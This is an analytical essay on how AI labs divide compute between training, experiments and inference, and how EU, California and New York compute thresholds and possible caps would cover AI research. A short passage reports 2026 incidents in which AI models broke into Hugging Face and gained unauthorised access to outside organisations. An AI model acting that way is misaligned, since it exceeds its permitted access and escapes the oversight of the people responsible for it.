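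If rollouts count as internal inference, Olmo 3 probably used more compute for internal inference than for its final training runs. Rollouts and synthetic data generation together took an estimated total of about 2.4 million H100-hours, compared with 1.4 million for the final runs excluding their rollouts. This estimate assumes that generating rollouts took two-thirds of the chip-hours in all of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, as it did in the final runs, and it converts synthetic data generation to H100-hours based on energy use.

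At frontier labs that do a great deal of reinforcement learning, the split between training and internal inference likely depends on how rollouts are counted. If reinforcement learning makes up half of a final run's chip-hours and generating rollouts takes two-thirds of that half, counting rollouts as inference moves a third of the run's chip-hours to internal inference. The shift could be much smaller when measured in FLOP.

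## Economic models of the split and of how far research depends on experiments

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives an economic argument that a lab should use about as much compute to train its models as to run them.

### Why training and inference might take equal shares

A lab can get better answers by training a model for longer or by having it do more work on each request, such as making several attempts and keeping the best. Within limits, more of one can replace some of the other. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI assumes that ten times as much training compute lets a lab cut inference compute tenfold with no loss of quality. Under this assumption, performance depends on *T* × *I*, where *T* is training compute and *I* is inference compute. The lab wants the smallest *T* + *I* that gives the *T* × *I* it needs.

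Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training (*T*) and 100 for inference (*I*), and can serve its customers equally well with any combination that has the same product *T* × *I*. It could then use 10 units for each, which reduces the total from 101 to 20. Raising *T* by 1% adds 1% of *T* and saves about 1% of *I*, so it reduces the total when *I* is larger, and the opposite change reduces it when *T* is larger. Total compute is therefore lowest when *T* = *I*.

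The result doesn't depend on an exact one-for-one tradeoff between training and inference compute. If ten times as much training compute cut inference compute a hundredfold, the lab should use two-thirds of its compute for training. An optimal split of ten to one in either direction would require a far more uneven tradeoff than any that Epoch AI found.

The argument also assumes that a lab can still trade extra training compute for savings on inference at the scale where it operates. Epoch AI considers this the assumption most likely to fail, because a lab may already have used up every known way to save on inference. The argument further assumes that a unit of compute costs the same in both uses and that the lab knows in advance how much its customers will use the model. "Training" here means training the model that answers the requests, so it corresponds to final training runs and excludes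 experiments.

Because of this last point, the prediction should be tested by comparing inference with final runs alone, so OpenAI's roughly even split between development and inference in 2025 doesn't confirm it. In 2024, OpenAI spent almost four times as much on inference as on final runs, or about thirty times as much excluding GPT-4.5, which didn't reach customers until 2025. MiniMax was much closer to parity, spending about $32 million on final runs over twelve months and $38 million on inference over nine. The argument may explain why neither use vanishes, but it doesn't predict the split at OpenAI.

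### Extending the argument to research

The same reasoning can be applied to research as an illustration. Suppose a lab divides its development compute between research, *R*, and a final run, *C*. Research makes training more efficient, so that each unit of compute in the final run does the work of several. If efficiency grows as *R* to the power *b*, the lab wants to maximize:

*R*ᵇ × *C*, with *R* + *C* fixed

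Moving 1 unit of compute from the final run (*C*) to research (*R*) raises efficiency by a fraction *b* ÷ *R* and shrinks the run by a fraction 1 ÷ *C*. The two effects balance when *R* = *b* × *C*, so research should take a share of *b* ÷ (1 + *b*). If *b* is 1, doubling research compute doubles efficiency, and the best split is even. With 100 units, an even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500, while 90 units of research and 10 of training give 90 × 10 = 900.

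A 90% share for research, as OpenAI's 2024 figures would suggest, would be best only if *b* were 9. Doubling research compute would then make training 512 times as efficient, far beyond anything observed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which implies a return of about 1 to all research effort, including staff. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute about two-thirds of the effect of research effort to compute, which would make *b* about 0.67 and the best research share 40%. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess that efficiency improves about tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise *b* to about 1.4 and the share to 58%.

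Some of the other 90% is internal inference. But even if internal inference took 20 of those 90 percentage points, experiments would still use seven times as much compute as final runs, so the simple model must be leaving something out.

One omission is that research done this year also improves later models. This matters most at a fast-growing lab, because its later models are trained with much more compute. Suppose this year's research goes into next year's model, and the lab's compute triples by then. The lab should then match its research to a final run three times the size of this year's. Even if *b* is only 1, research takes 75% of this year's development compute.

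Final runs are also limited in length, because a lab wants to release its model before its rivals do, and in size, because a single run needs many closely connected chips. If a run can use at most half of a lab's chips for at most four months, it takes at most a sixth of the year's compute, however valuable a longer run would be. This limit would explain a high research share only if the lab had no better use for the remaining chips, such as another final run or serving more customers.

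Unreleased models also raise the measured research share, because their training counts as experiments. If half of a lab's large-run compute goes to models it never releases, its final-run share is half what it would otherwise be. With threefold growth and a *b* of 1, the final-run share would fall from 25% to 12.5%, close to the estimates for OpenAI and Z.ai. These assumptions are invented, but the example shows that the final-run share can be small without extraordinary returns to research.

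Competition could raise or lower the share of compute that labs spend on research experiments. A lab that expects rivals to copy its findings has less reason to run experiments, while a lab that profits from being a few months ahead has more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that leading labs also copy smaller ones by reading what they publish.

### What a cut in experiment compute would do

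If experiments take most development compute because they are the best way to make progress, cutting them should slow progress. Two recent models make assumptions about how much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides a lab's compute among customers, safety research and capability research, and assumes that quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles the pace of progress. The pace is therefore proportional to the square root of capability research compute, so halving that compute would reduce the pace to 71% of its previous level, and a 90% cut would reduce it to 32%.

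*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) makes the same assumption and also shows how quickly growth makes up for a cut. In its scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months and half of it goes to capability research. A lab that starts a year late can follow the same research path with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, because its total has quadrupled in the meantime. By the same logic, a one-time cut of three-quarters would set a lab's research compute back by a year, and it would then grow again from the lower level. In both models, however, the square-root relationship is assumed rather than measured.

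Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further by assuming that experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve, so hiring more researchers or running more AI agents makes no difference. They chose this assumption because it was plausible and kept the model simple, and they say it would fail if a lab could speed up research with labour alone.

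### Can researchers replace compute?

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one largely makes up for less of the other, as with gas and electric heating. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, as with cars and drivers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. When it is zero, the scarcer input alone determines the output.

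The table shows how the pace of research would change in a lab where compute and labour start out equally important. It uses the standard constant elasticity of substitution formula, with the starting pace set to 100%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Compute halved | Compute halved, ten times the labour | Compute cut by 90%, ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 73% | 374% | 302% |
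| 1 | 71% | 224% | 100% |
| 0.5 (complements) | 67% | 95% | 20% |
| 0 (scarcer input decides) | 50% | 50% | 10% |

If labour stays the same, halving compute has a fairly similar effect in the first three cases. The elasticity matters far more when labour grows, as it could if AI agents do the work of researchers. With an elasticity of 2, ten times the labour would more than compensate for a 90% cut in compute, but with an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could restore the original pace after a 50% cut.

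Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024, so if the two are good substitutes, labs should have responded by using far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, to measure how strongly compute per employee rose with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

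The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu replaced raw research compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run. They made this change because researchers may need to test ideas at close to the full size of a frontier model. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of about zero would make experiments and labour near-perfect complements. Although each computing operation became cheaper, frontier models grew so fast that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without those experiments.

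The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of the estimated training compute of released models, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's later estimate implies that research used about nine times as much compute as training, so one-third was probably far too low. (Cheryl Wu worked on both studies.) This error wouldn't change the estimated elasticities if the true ratio was constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a changing ratio could badly distort the frontier version, because by fixing the ratio they in effect assumed that labs could always run the same number of frontier-sized experiments.

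The other inputs are also rough. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The estimate for raw compute falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020. It falls to 0.89, just within the range for complements, if compute prices are calculated differently. The frontier estimate stays near or below zero in every check, but all the checks rely on the same assumed ratio. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

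Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case in which the elasticity is exactly 1 and compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort. Ten times the labour would then roughly double research effort if compute stayed the same, while halving compute with labour unchanged would reduce it to 63% of its original level. They propose experiments to settle the question, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

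### Do new ideas need large tests?

The two versions of Whitfill and Wu's estimate differ over whether researchers must test ideas at close to full size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that size matters. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and retrained the models, but the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

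Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes and found that the largest gains depend on scale. The main example is the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows as models get bigger. The other example is Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that an important idea may look unimpressive in a small test, so limits on compute could prevent researchers from finding good algorithms as well as from benefiting from them.

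*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly found that several advances that had helped large models did nothing for a small one or made it slightly worse, while others helped at every size. Conversely, Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.

Gundlach and colleagues' biggest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they extrapolated to as much as 10²³, which leaves a large gap in their evidence. Their experiments also leave out improvements in training data and post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It isn't clear whether improvements in data need large tests.

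An idea that is useful at large scale may also be discoverable at small scale. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations found in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half used no more compute than it took to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, and a quarter used a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight chips, even though the transformer is the most scale-dependent improvement that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

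These figures probably understate how much compute a lab needs. Barnett counted only the experiments in each published paper, which excludes failed attempts and later tests at full size. Closed labs may also depend on larger experiments than open ones. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the typical innovation would need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. But much of that growth may have occurred because researchers had more compute available. Barnett expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

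Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argues more broadly that labs could manage with less compute. Abundant AI labour could design better experiments, extrapolate from smaller ones and stop failing ones early. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also argues. If compute and labour were as hard to substitute for each other as machines and workers in American manufacturing, unlimited AI labour could speed up algorithmic progress only about sixfold with compute held fixed. Davidson finds a limit below tenfold implausible and thinks the true limit is probably above thirtyfold.

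A commenter on Davidson's post objects that these limits depend on an arbitrary starting point. The calculation assumes that compute and labour are balanced today. But compute for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012 and labour by only three or four, so if the two were balanced in 2012, they can't be balanced now.

Davidson also argues that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of frontier-sized experiments that anyone could run has therefore fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck, but the findings of Gundlach and colleagues weaken that evidence. If much of the measured improvement came from using the transformer at ever larger scales, efficiency would have kept rising even if researchers had discovered little new.

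Small experiments have produced some of the most important ideas, but a lab probably still needs larger ones to learn which ideas are worth using in a very expensive final run. A cut in research compute that still allowed some large experiments would probably slow progress much less than one that ruled them out.

### How freely labs move chips between uses

All of these models assume that a lab can move compute to whichever use is most valuable. The clearest evidence that labs do this comes from OpenAI, which lacked the chips to serve everyone when its new image generator became unexpectedly popular in March 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the company took "a bunch of compute from research" to meet the demand, which he described as "sacrificing the future for the present" (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*). Sam Altman, its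 chief executive, said at the time that OpenAI had no large reserve of idle chips, so it borrowed compute from research and delayed new features (Okemwa's *Sam Altman says "OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural things"*).

Chips also move between uses within development. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it started at 1% or less. After the Astra restriction that August, most of the affected chips moved to other models within a week.

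Moving chips from customers to research may be harder than moving them the other way. A lab can pause an experiment without anyone outside noticing, but customers notice slow or missing answers. A large training run also needs thousands of chips with fast connections in one place, while a lab can serve customers from many smaller sites. Small experiments are less demanding and could run at night on chips that customers leave idle. No lab has published a record of such transfers, so outsiders don't know how much compute moves in a typical month.

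Customer demand may put growing pressure on research. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. Yet The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes brokers' accounts of AI start-ups that may have committed to too many servers. A lab that had to cut its experiments could therefore rent its spare chips to another developer, which might run its own experiments on them.

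## What training-compute thresholds in law count and miss

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use training compute to decide which AI models need the closest oversight. They count compute separately for each model, so they leave out most of a lab's experiments and nearly all of its inference.

### The rules and their numbers

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A developer can try to show that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

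California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year face the heaviest duties. Lawmakers first proposed a $100 million revenue test, which a California State Assembly bill analysis describes as a way to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

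New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk says its compute threshold and revenue test match California's. The original version instead defined a "large developer" as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. That test would have excluded few companies, because a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million. It also didn't count spending on smaller experiments. A 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

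An earlier federal rule, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, covered computing clusters as well as models. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. This applied to networked machines in a single data centre that could together perform 10²⁰ operations per second, the peak 16-bit speed of about 101,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

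The table shows which of the four uses of compute count towards each threshold.

| Rule | Final training run | Experiments | Internal inference | Customer inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP per model | Yes | No, except possibly a large unreleased model | Private synthetic data and, by implication, rollouts | No |
| SB 53, 10²⁶ FLOP per model | Yes | Only a model that exceeds the threshold by itself | Probably rollouts; synthetic data unclear | No |
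| RAISE Act, 10²⁶ FLOP per model | Yes | Only a model that exceeds the threshold by itself | Probably rollouts; synthetic data unclear | No |
| 2023 order, 10²⁶ FLOP per model (revoked) | Yes | Only a model that exceeds the threshold by itself | Unclear | No |
| 2023 order, 10²⁰ FLOP per second per cluster (revoked) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is "yes" throughout because the cluster rule measured the chips' capacity, regardless of how their owner used them. But the rule required only a report, which didn't have to break down the compute by use.

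### What goes into the European count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain the most detailed counting rules. They don't bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a developer should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

That includes synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible. If a lab generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. The annex on counting doesn't mention reinforcement-learning rollouts by name, but they are also private text that a model generates for training, so the same rule should cover them, including the attempts the lab throws away.

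The Commission lets developers leave out:

- exploratory research that only teaches the staff something, such as how to train more efficiently;
- failed experiments in generating synthetic data;
- evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model;
- the training of a larger "parent" model whose answers the new model learns from;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning.

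Most experiments fall under the first item, so a discarded training run can be treated differently from discarded data. The 90 rejected samples count because the lab needed them to select the other 10. A failed run would count if the lab used its weights as the starting point for its next model, but not if the lab abandoned the weights and only learned from the result.

The table applies these rules to an invented project.

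| Activity | FLOP | Counts in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, with rollouts | 2 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, with rejected samples | 3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Evaluations | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Exploratory experiments | 40 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Training an unreleased parent model | 30 × 10²⁴ | Not towards this model |

The final training run took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Including the compute used to generate synthetic data pushes the count over the threshold, to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even that count covers only about 13% of the project's compute.

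The log of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, suggests how much this rule could matter in practice. Final runs and synthetic data each took about 16% of that project's energy. A lab with the same split that kept its data private would count up to about 32% of its project in Europe, but perhaps only 16% in California, if SB 53 leaves synthetic data out. (Olmo 3 itself is far too small to reach either threshold.)

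*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objects to counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, arguing that it has no direct connection to the data that ends up in the final training mixture. The complaint is fair as a point about record-keeping, because a lab may generate text for several projects and use a little of it in each. But excluding this compute would let a lab lower its count by moving work from training to data generation.

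The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, so the developer in the example could report 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith and stay below the threshold.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. When the original developer modifies its own model, all the added compute counts toward the model's total training compute.

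### How much research fits below the thresholds

OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 30% utilization, a fleet of that size performs about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second) ≈ 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days

It could reach the European threshold in about five and a half hours. In practice, a lab would train one model on part of its fleet for much longer, but the calculation shows how small these amounts are compared with the computation a frontier lab can do in a year.

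If the lab ran ten thousand separate experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP each, together they would use 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the American threshold and a thousand times the European one. Each experiment would still be well below both thresholds. Running them all would occupy the fleet for about 230 days and cost roughly $19 billion at $2 per chip-hour. That is more than OpenAI spent on all its compute in 2025, but well within the $50 billion it planned to spend in 2026.

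Each of these experiments would exceed a lower European threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission generally treats a model that can generate language, images or video as "general-purpose". That classification brings lighter duties, such as documentation. But the AI Act's definition excludes models that a developer uses for research before placing them on the market, so experiments that never leave the lab wouldn't trigger those duties either.

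A lab can come under SB 53 without releasing a model, because the law applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. Law firms describe the scope of New York's law differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes it as applying to developers that make their models available in the state, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* includes models developed or operating there. In Europe, whether the law covers a very large unreleased model depends on the disputed research exemption.

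A lab can also use a large private model to train a smaller one that it sells. The European count for the smaller model includes the compute used to generate its training text with the large model, but not the compute used to train the large model. New York's original act tried to address this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. The amended act's definition, as given by Davis Wright Tremaine, depends only on the 10²⁶ threshold.

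### What the duties cover once a model crosses the threshold

The duties that a threshold triggers may still cover compute that doesn't count towards it. For example, California's SB 53 doesn't count internal inference towards its threshold, but it requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, including risk from the internal use of their frontier models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites this requirement as a sign that lawmakers are paying more attention to models that stay inside a company.

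The plan must cover the possibility that a model gets around the lab's oversight, and the lab must describe how it reviews its safeguards before using a frontier model extensively internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that "catastrophic" means, for example, contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage.

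These duties concern danger, not the amount of compute, although a lab that ran many more agents might need to revise its risk assessment. They also apply only to frontier models, so the internal-use duty wouldn't cover a lab's research agents if they ran on a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, even if a larger model had already made the lab a frontier developer.

In the EU, the developer of a systemic-risk model must manage the model's risks throughout its lifecycle. The European Commission considers the lifecycle to begin at the start of the large pre-training run and to include everything the developer later does to the model. Smaller tests before that run are not part of the lifecycle.

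A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, deals more directly with AI research. Pistillo notes that it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must also report how they have used a model, including to develop other models. A regulator could therefore learn that a lab's agents help build its next model, but the code doesn't appear to require the lab to report how much compute those agents use.

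### The dispute over Europe's research exemption

Two provisions of the AI Act exempt research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Neither makes clear whether a general-purpose model is exempt when a lab keeps it for its own staff and uses it to do AI research.

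Pistillo sets out an argument that the Act does apply. A lab that gives its staff a coding agent has built a model into a working system and put that system into service for its own use. The Act's preamble says that a model inside such a system should count as placed on the market, which would end the exemption for earlier testing. The exemption for scientific research wouldn't apply either, because the preamble distinguishes scientific from "product-oriented" research, and a lab that uses an agent to build its next product is doing product-oriented research.

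Pistillo borrows from the EU's rules on chemicals to separate the two kinds of research. Those rules regulate small, controlled laboratory work more lightly than work to improve production. By analogy, a model trained only to study how deception arises would be exempt, while one that makes training runs more efficient would not. He acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data-protection law defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work.

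The text also supports the opposite view. The preamble says the duties for models don't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A lab could argue that its products would work without its research agents, but a regulator could reply that those agents are now essential to building the next product. Pistillo considers the question open. His argument also depends on a link to Europe, such as staff there who use the agent or its output, and American labs could try to avoid such a link.

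Two incidents in the summer of 2026 made this a practical dispute. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI reported that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

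In October, the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of their models. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, objected that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to a Euronews article cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official said that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but can act if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

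Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If so, the Act would cover more of a lab's internal work than Scannell thinks it does.

Even if the Commission wins, the law might cover little of a lab's research compute. In the official's view, experiments remain exempt as long as nothing escapes, however many chips they use. Under Pistillo's reading, the law would cover the agents that staff use every day, but not necessarily the thousands of small training runs those agents start.

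### Does training compute identify the right models?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the best-known case for using training compute in regulation. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can also measure compute more easily than danger, and can estimate it before training.

Regulators can get earlier warning from a compute estimate than from a test of the finished model's abilities. The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP.

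A high threshold also spares small developers. Even a run at the European threshold costs about $16 million, so a university group or a young company is unlikely to cross it by accident. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter for risk, after which regulators should look at the model itself.

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is too weak and changes too quickly for a fixed number to work well. Better data and training methods let small models match older, larger ones. Epoch AI's example of how post-training reduced the cost of OpenAI's models shows how large this effect can be. If a better method cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance ninefold, a model that once took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be matched by one that takes about 2.2 × 10²⁵, which is below the American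 threshold.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models as compute gets cheaper. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Raising it would exempt more harmless models, but also more efficient and possibly dangerous ones. California's legislature acknowledged a similar problem in SB 53, warning that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*,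 2025).

Ord (2025) raises a different problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. A model can often do better work if it gets more compute for each task, for example to reason for longer or try many approaches. A training threshold doesn't count this extra compute, because the model's training compute stays the same. A lab could keep such a model for its own researchers and give it far more compute per task than any customer would pay for.

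Europe's counting rules address part of this objection. They include inference that produces private training data in the compute total of the model trained on that data, but exclude inference that only produces answers, code or research ideas.

Hooker's and Ord's objections are serious for a rule meant to find dangerous models. A compute threshold can still be useful as a rough filter if regulators update it and can designate models it misses, as the Commission can.

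Better estimates of each model's risk wouldn't help limit research, because the thresholds don't restrict a lab's total compute. Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve this either. A run of 10²³ FLOP costs only about $160,000, so a threshold at that level would affect many universities and startups, while a frontier lab could still run any number of smaller experiments.

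## Which compute caps would reach AI research

Existing laws don't limit how much compute a lab may use. A cap's effect on research would depend on which uses it covered and how easily the lab could move its chips to uses it didn't cover.

This example uses rounded versions of Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024. The lab spends $0.5 billion a year on final training runs, $4.5 billion on other development and $2 billion on customer inference. Outsiders don't know how the $4.5 billion is divided, so the split used here, $3.5 billion for experiments and $1 billion for internal inference, is an assumption.

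Halving the compute used for final training runs would free $0.25 billion of compute, enough to increase the compute for other development by about 6%. Banning final runs would leave 90% of development compute in use, or all of it if the lab moved the freed chips to experiments.

| Limit | Direct cut | Development compute if the lab moves the chips to other development | What an inspector must measure |
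|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs halved | $0.25 billion | $5 billion | Which runs produced released models |
| Final runs banned | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | Which runs produced released models |
| No run above 10²⁵ FLOP | About $0.4 billion, plus any oversized experiments | $5 billion | Compute of every large run and the runs it builds on |
| Experiments halved | $1.75 billion | $5 billion | Purpose of every training job |
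| Internal inference halved | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | User, model and purpose of each internal request |
| All development halved | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | All the lab's chips, and the share serving customers |

Labs can move chips between uses quickly, as OpenAI did within a week of restricting work on its Astra model. But a lab presumably already uses its chips where they help most, so moving them would make them less useful. A narrow cap would therefore still slow research somewhat, though by less than the size of the cut suggests.

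### Limits on training runs

If a law banned final runs but defined them by release, a lab could easily avoid the ban by keeping new models for its own staff. A cap on the size of every run would apply whether or not the model was released. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $16 million of compute, would rule out a run like GPT-4.5's, which used roughly 23 times as much. It would also rule out trial runs and runs for unreleased models above that size. Such runs could account for much of a lab's experiment compute, since a small minority of runs used most of the compute in Kyutai's Moshi project.

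The lab's $4.5 billion would still pay for about 280 runs at the limit. The lab could also train one large model in stages and call each stage a separate run, so a regulator would have to add up the compute of each model and everything it builds on. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list some of the puzzles this creates. If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, should the repeated work count twice? If a very large model discovers a more efficient design, should some of its compute count toward a small model that uses the design? *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting repeated work and abandoned branches, because developers could otherwise hide substantial parts of the development process.

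Large training runs are comparatively easy to find because they occupy thousands of connected chips for weeks. If these runs were capped, customers could keep using existing models, but later models would have to improve through better methods or more inference per request, which makes each answer more expensive.

Lifland warns that delaying only the training runs would create a "software overhang". Researchers would keep finding better methods, and the lab could apply them all at once when training resumed, causing a sudden jump in capability. In the meantime, rivals could steal the unused methods.

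### Limits on experiments or internal inference

A yearly budget that halved the lab's experiments would cut seven times as much compute as halving its final runs. If the lab used the freed chips to serve customers, it could give them 88% more compute, although they would probably wait longer for better models. The budget is weak because it relies on labels, so the lab could describe experiments as product training and release many minor variants to support the claim. It could also pay a partner to run experiments elsewhere.

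Barnett describes a budget that would limit all the operations an actor could perform in a given period, whatever their purpose. A central cloud provider or mechanisms on the chips would count the operations. His example is 10²¹ FLOP a month, which is only about $1,600 of H100 time. Such a budget would also restrict customer inference, unless the lab served customers from separate chips.

A cap that halved internal inference would free enough compute to expand experiments by 14%. It would apply to the coding agents staff use and to synthetic data generation, and also to reinforcement-learning rollouts if the regulator counted them as inference. It would also apply to safety evaluations and the models that monitor agents, so customers could get less thoroughly tested products. Staff could get around the cap by using the lab's public product, or a rival's, through an ordinary customer account.

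A regulator could instead restrict which models do research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested letting labs use for research only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Labs could run as many agents as before, but with older models.

### Limits on all development compute

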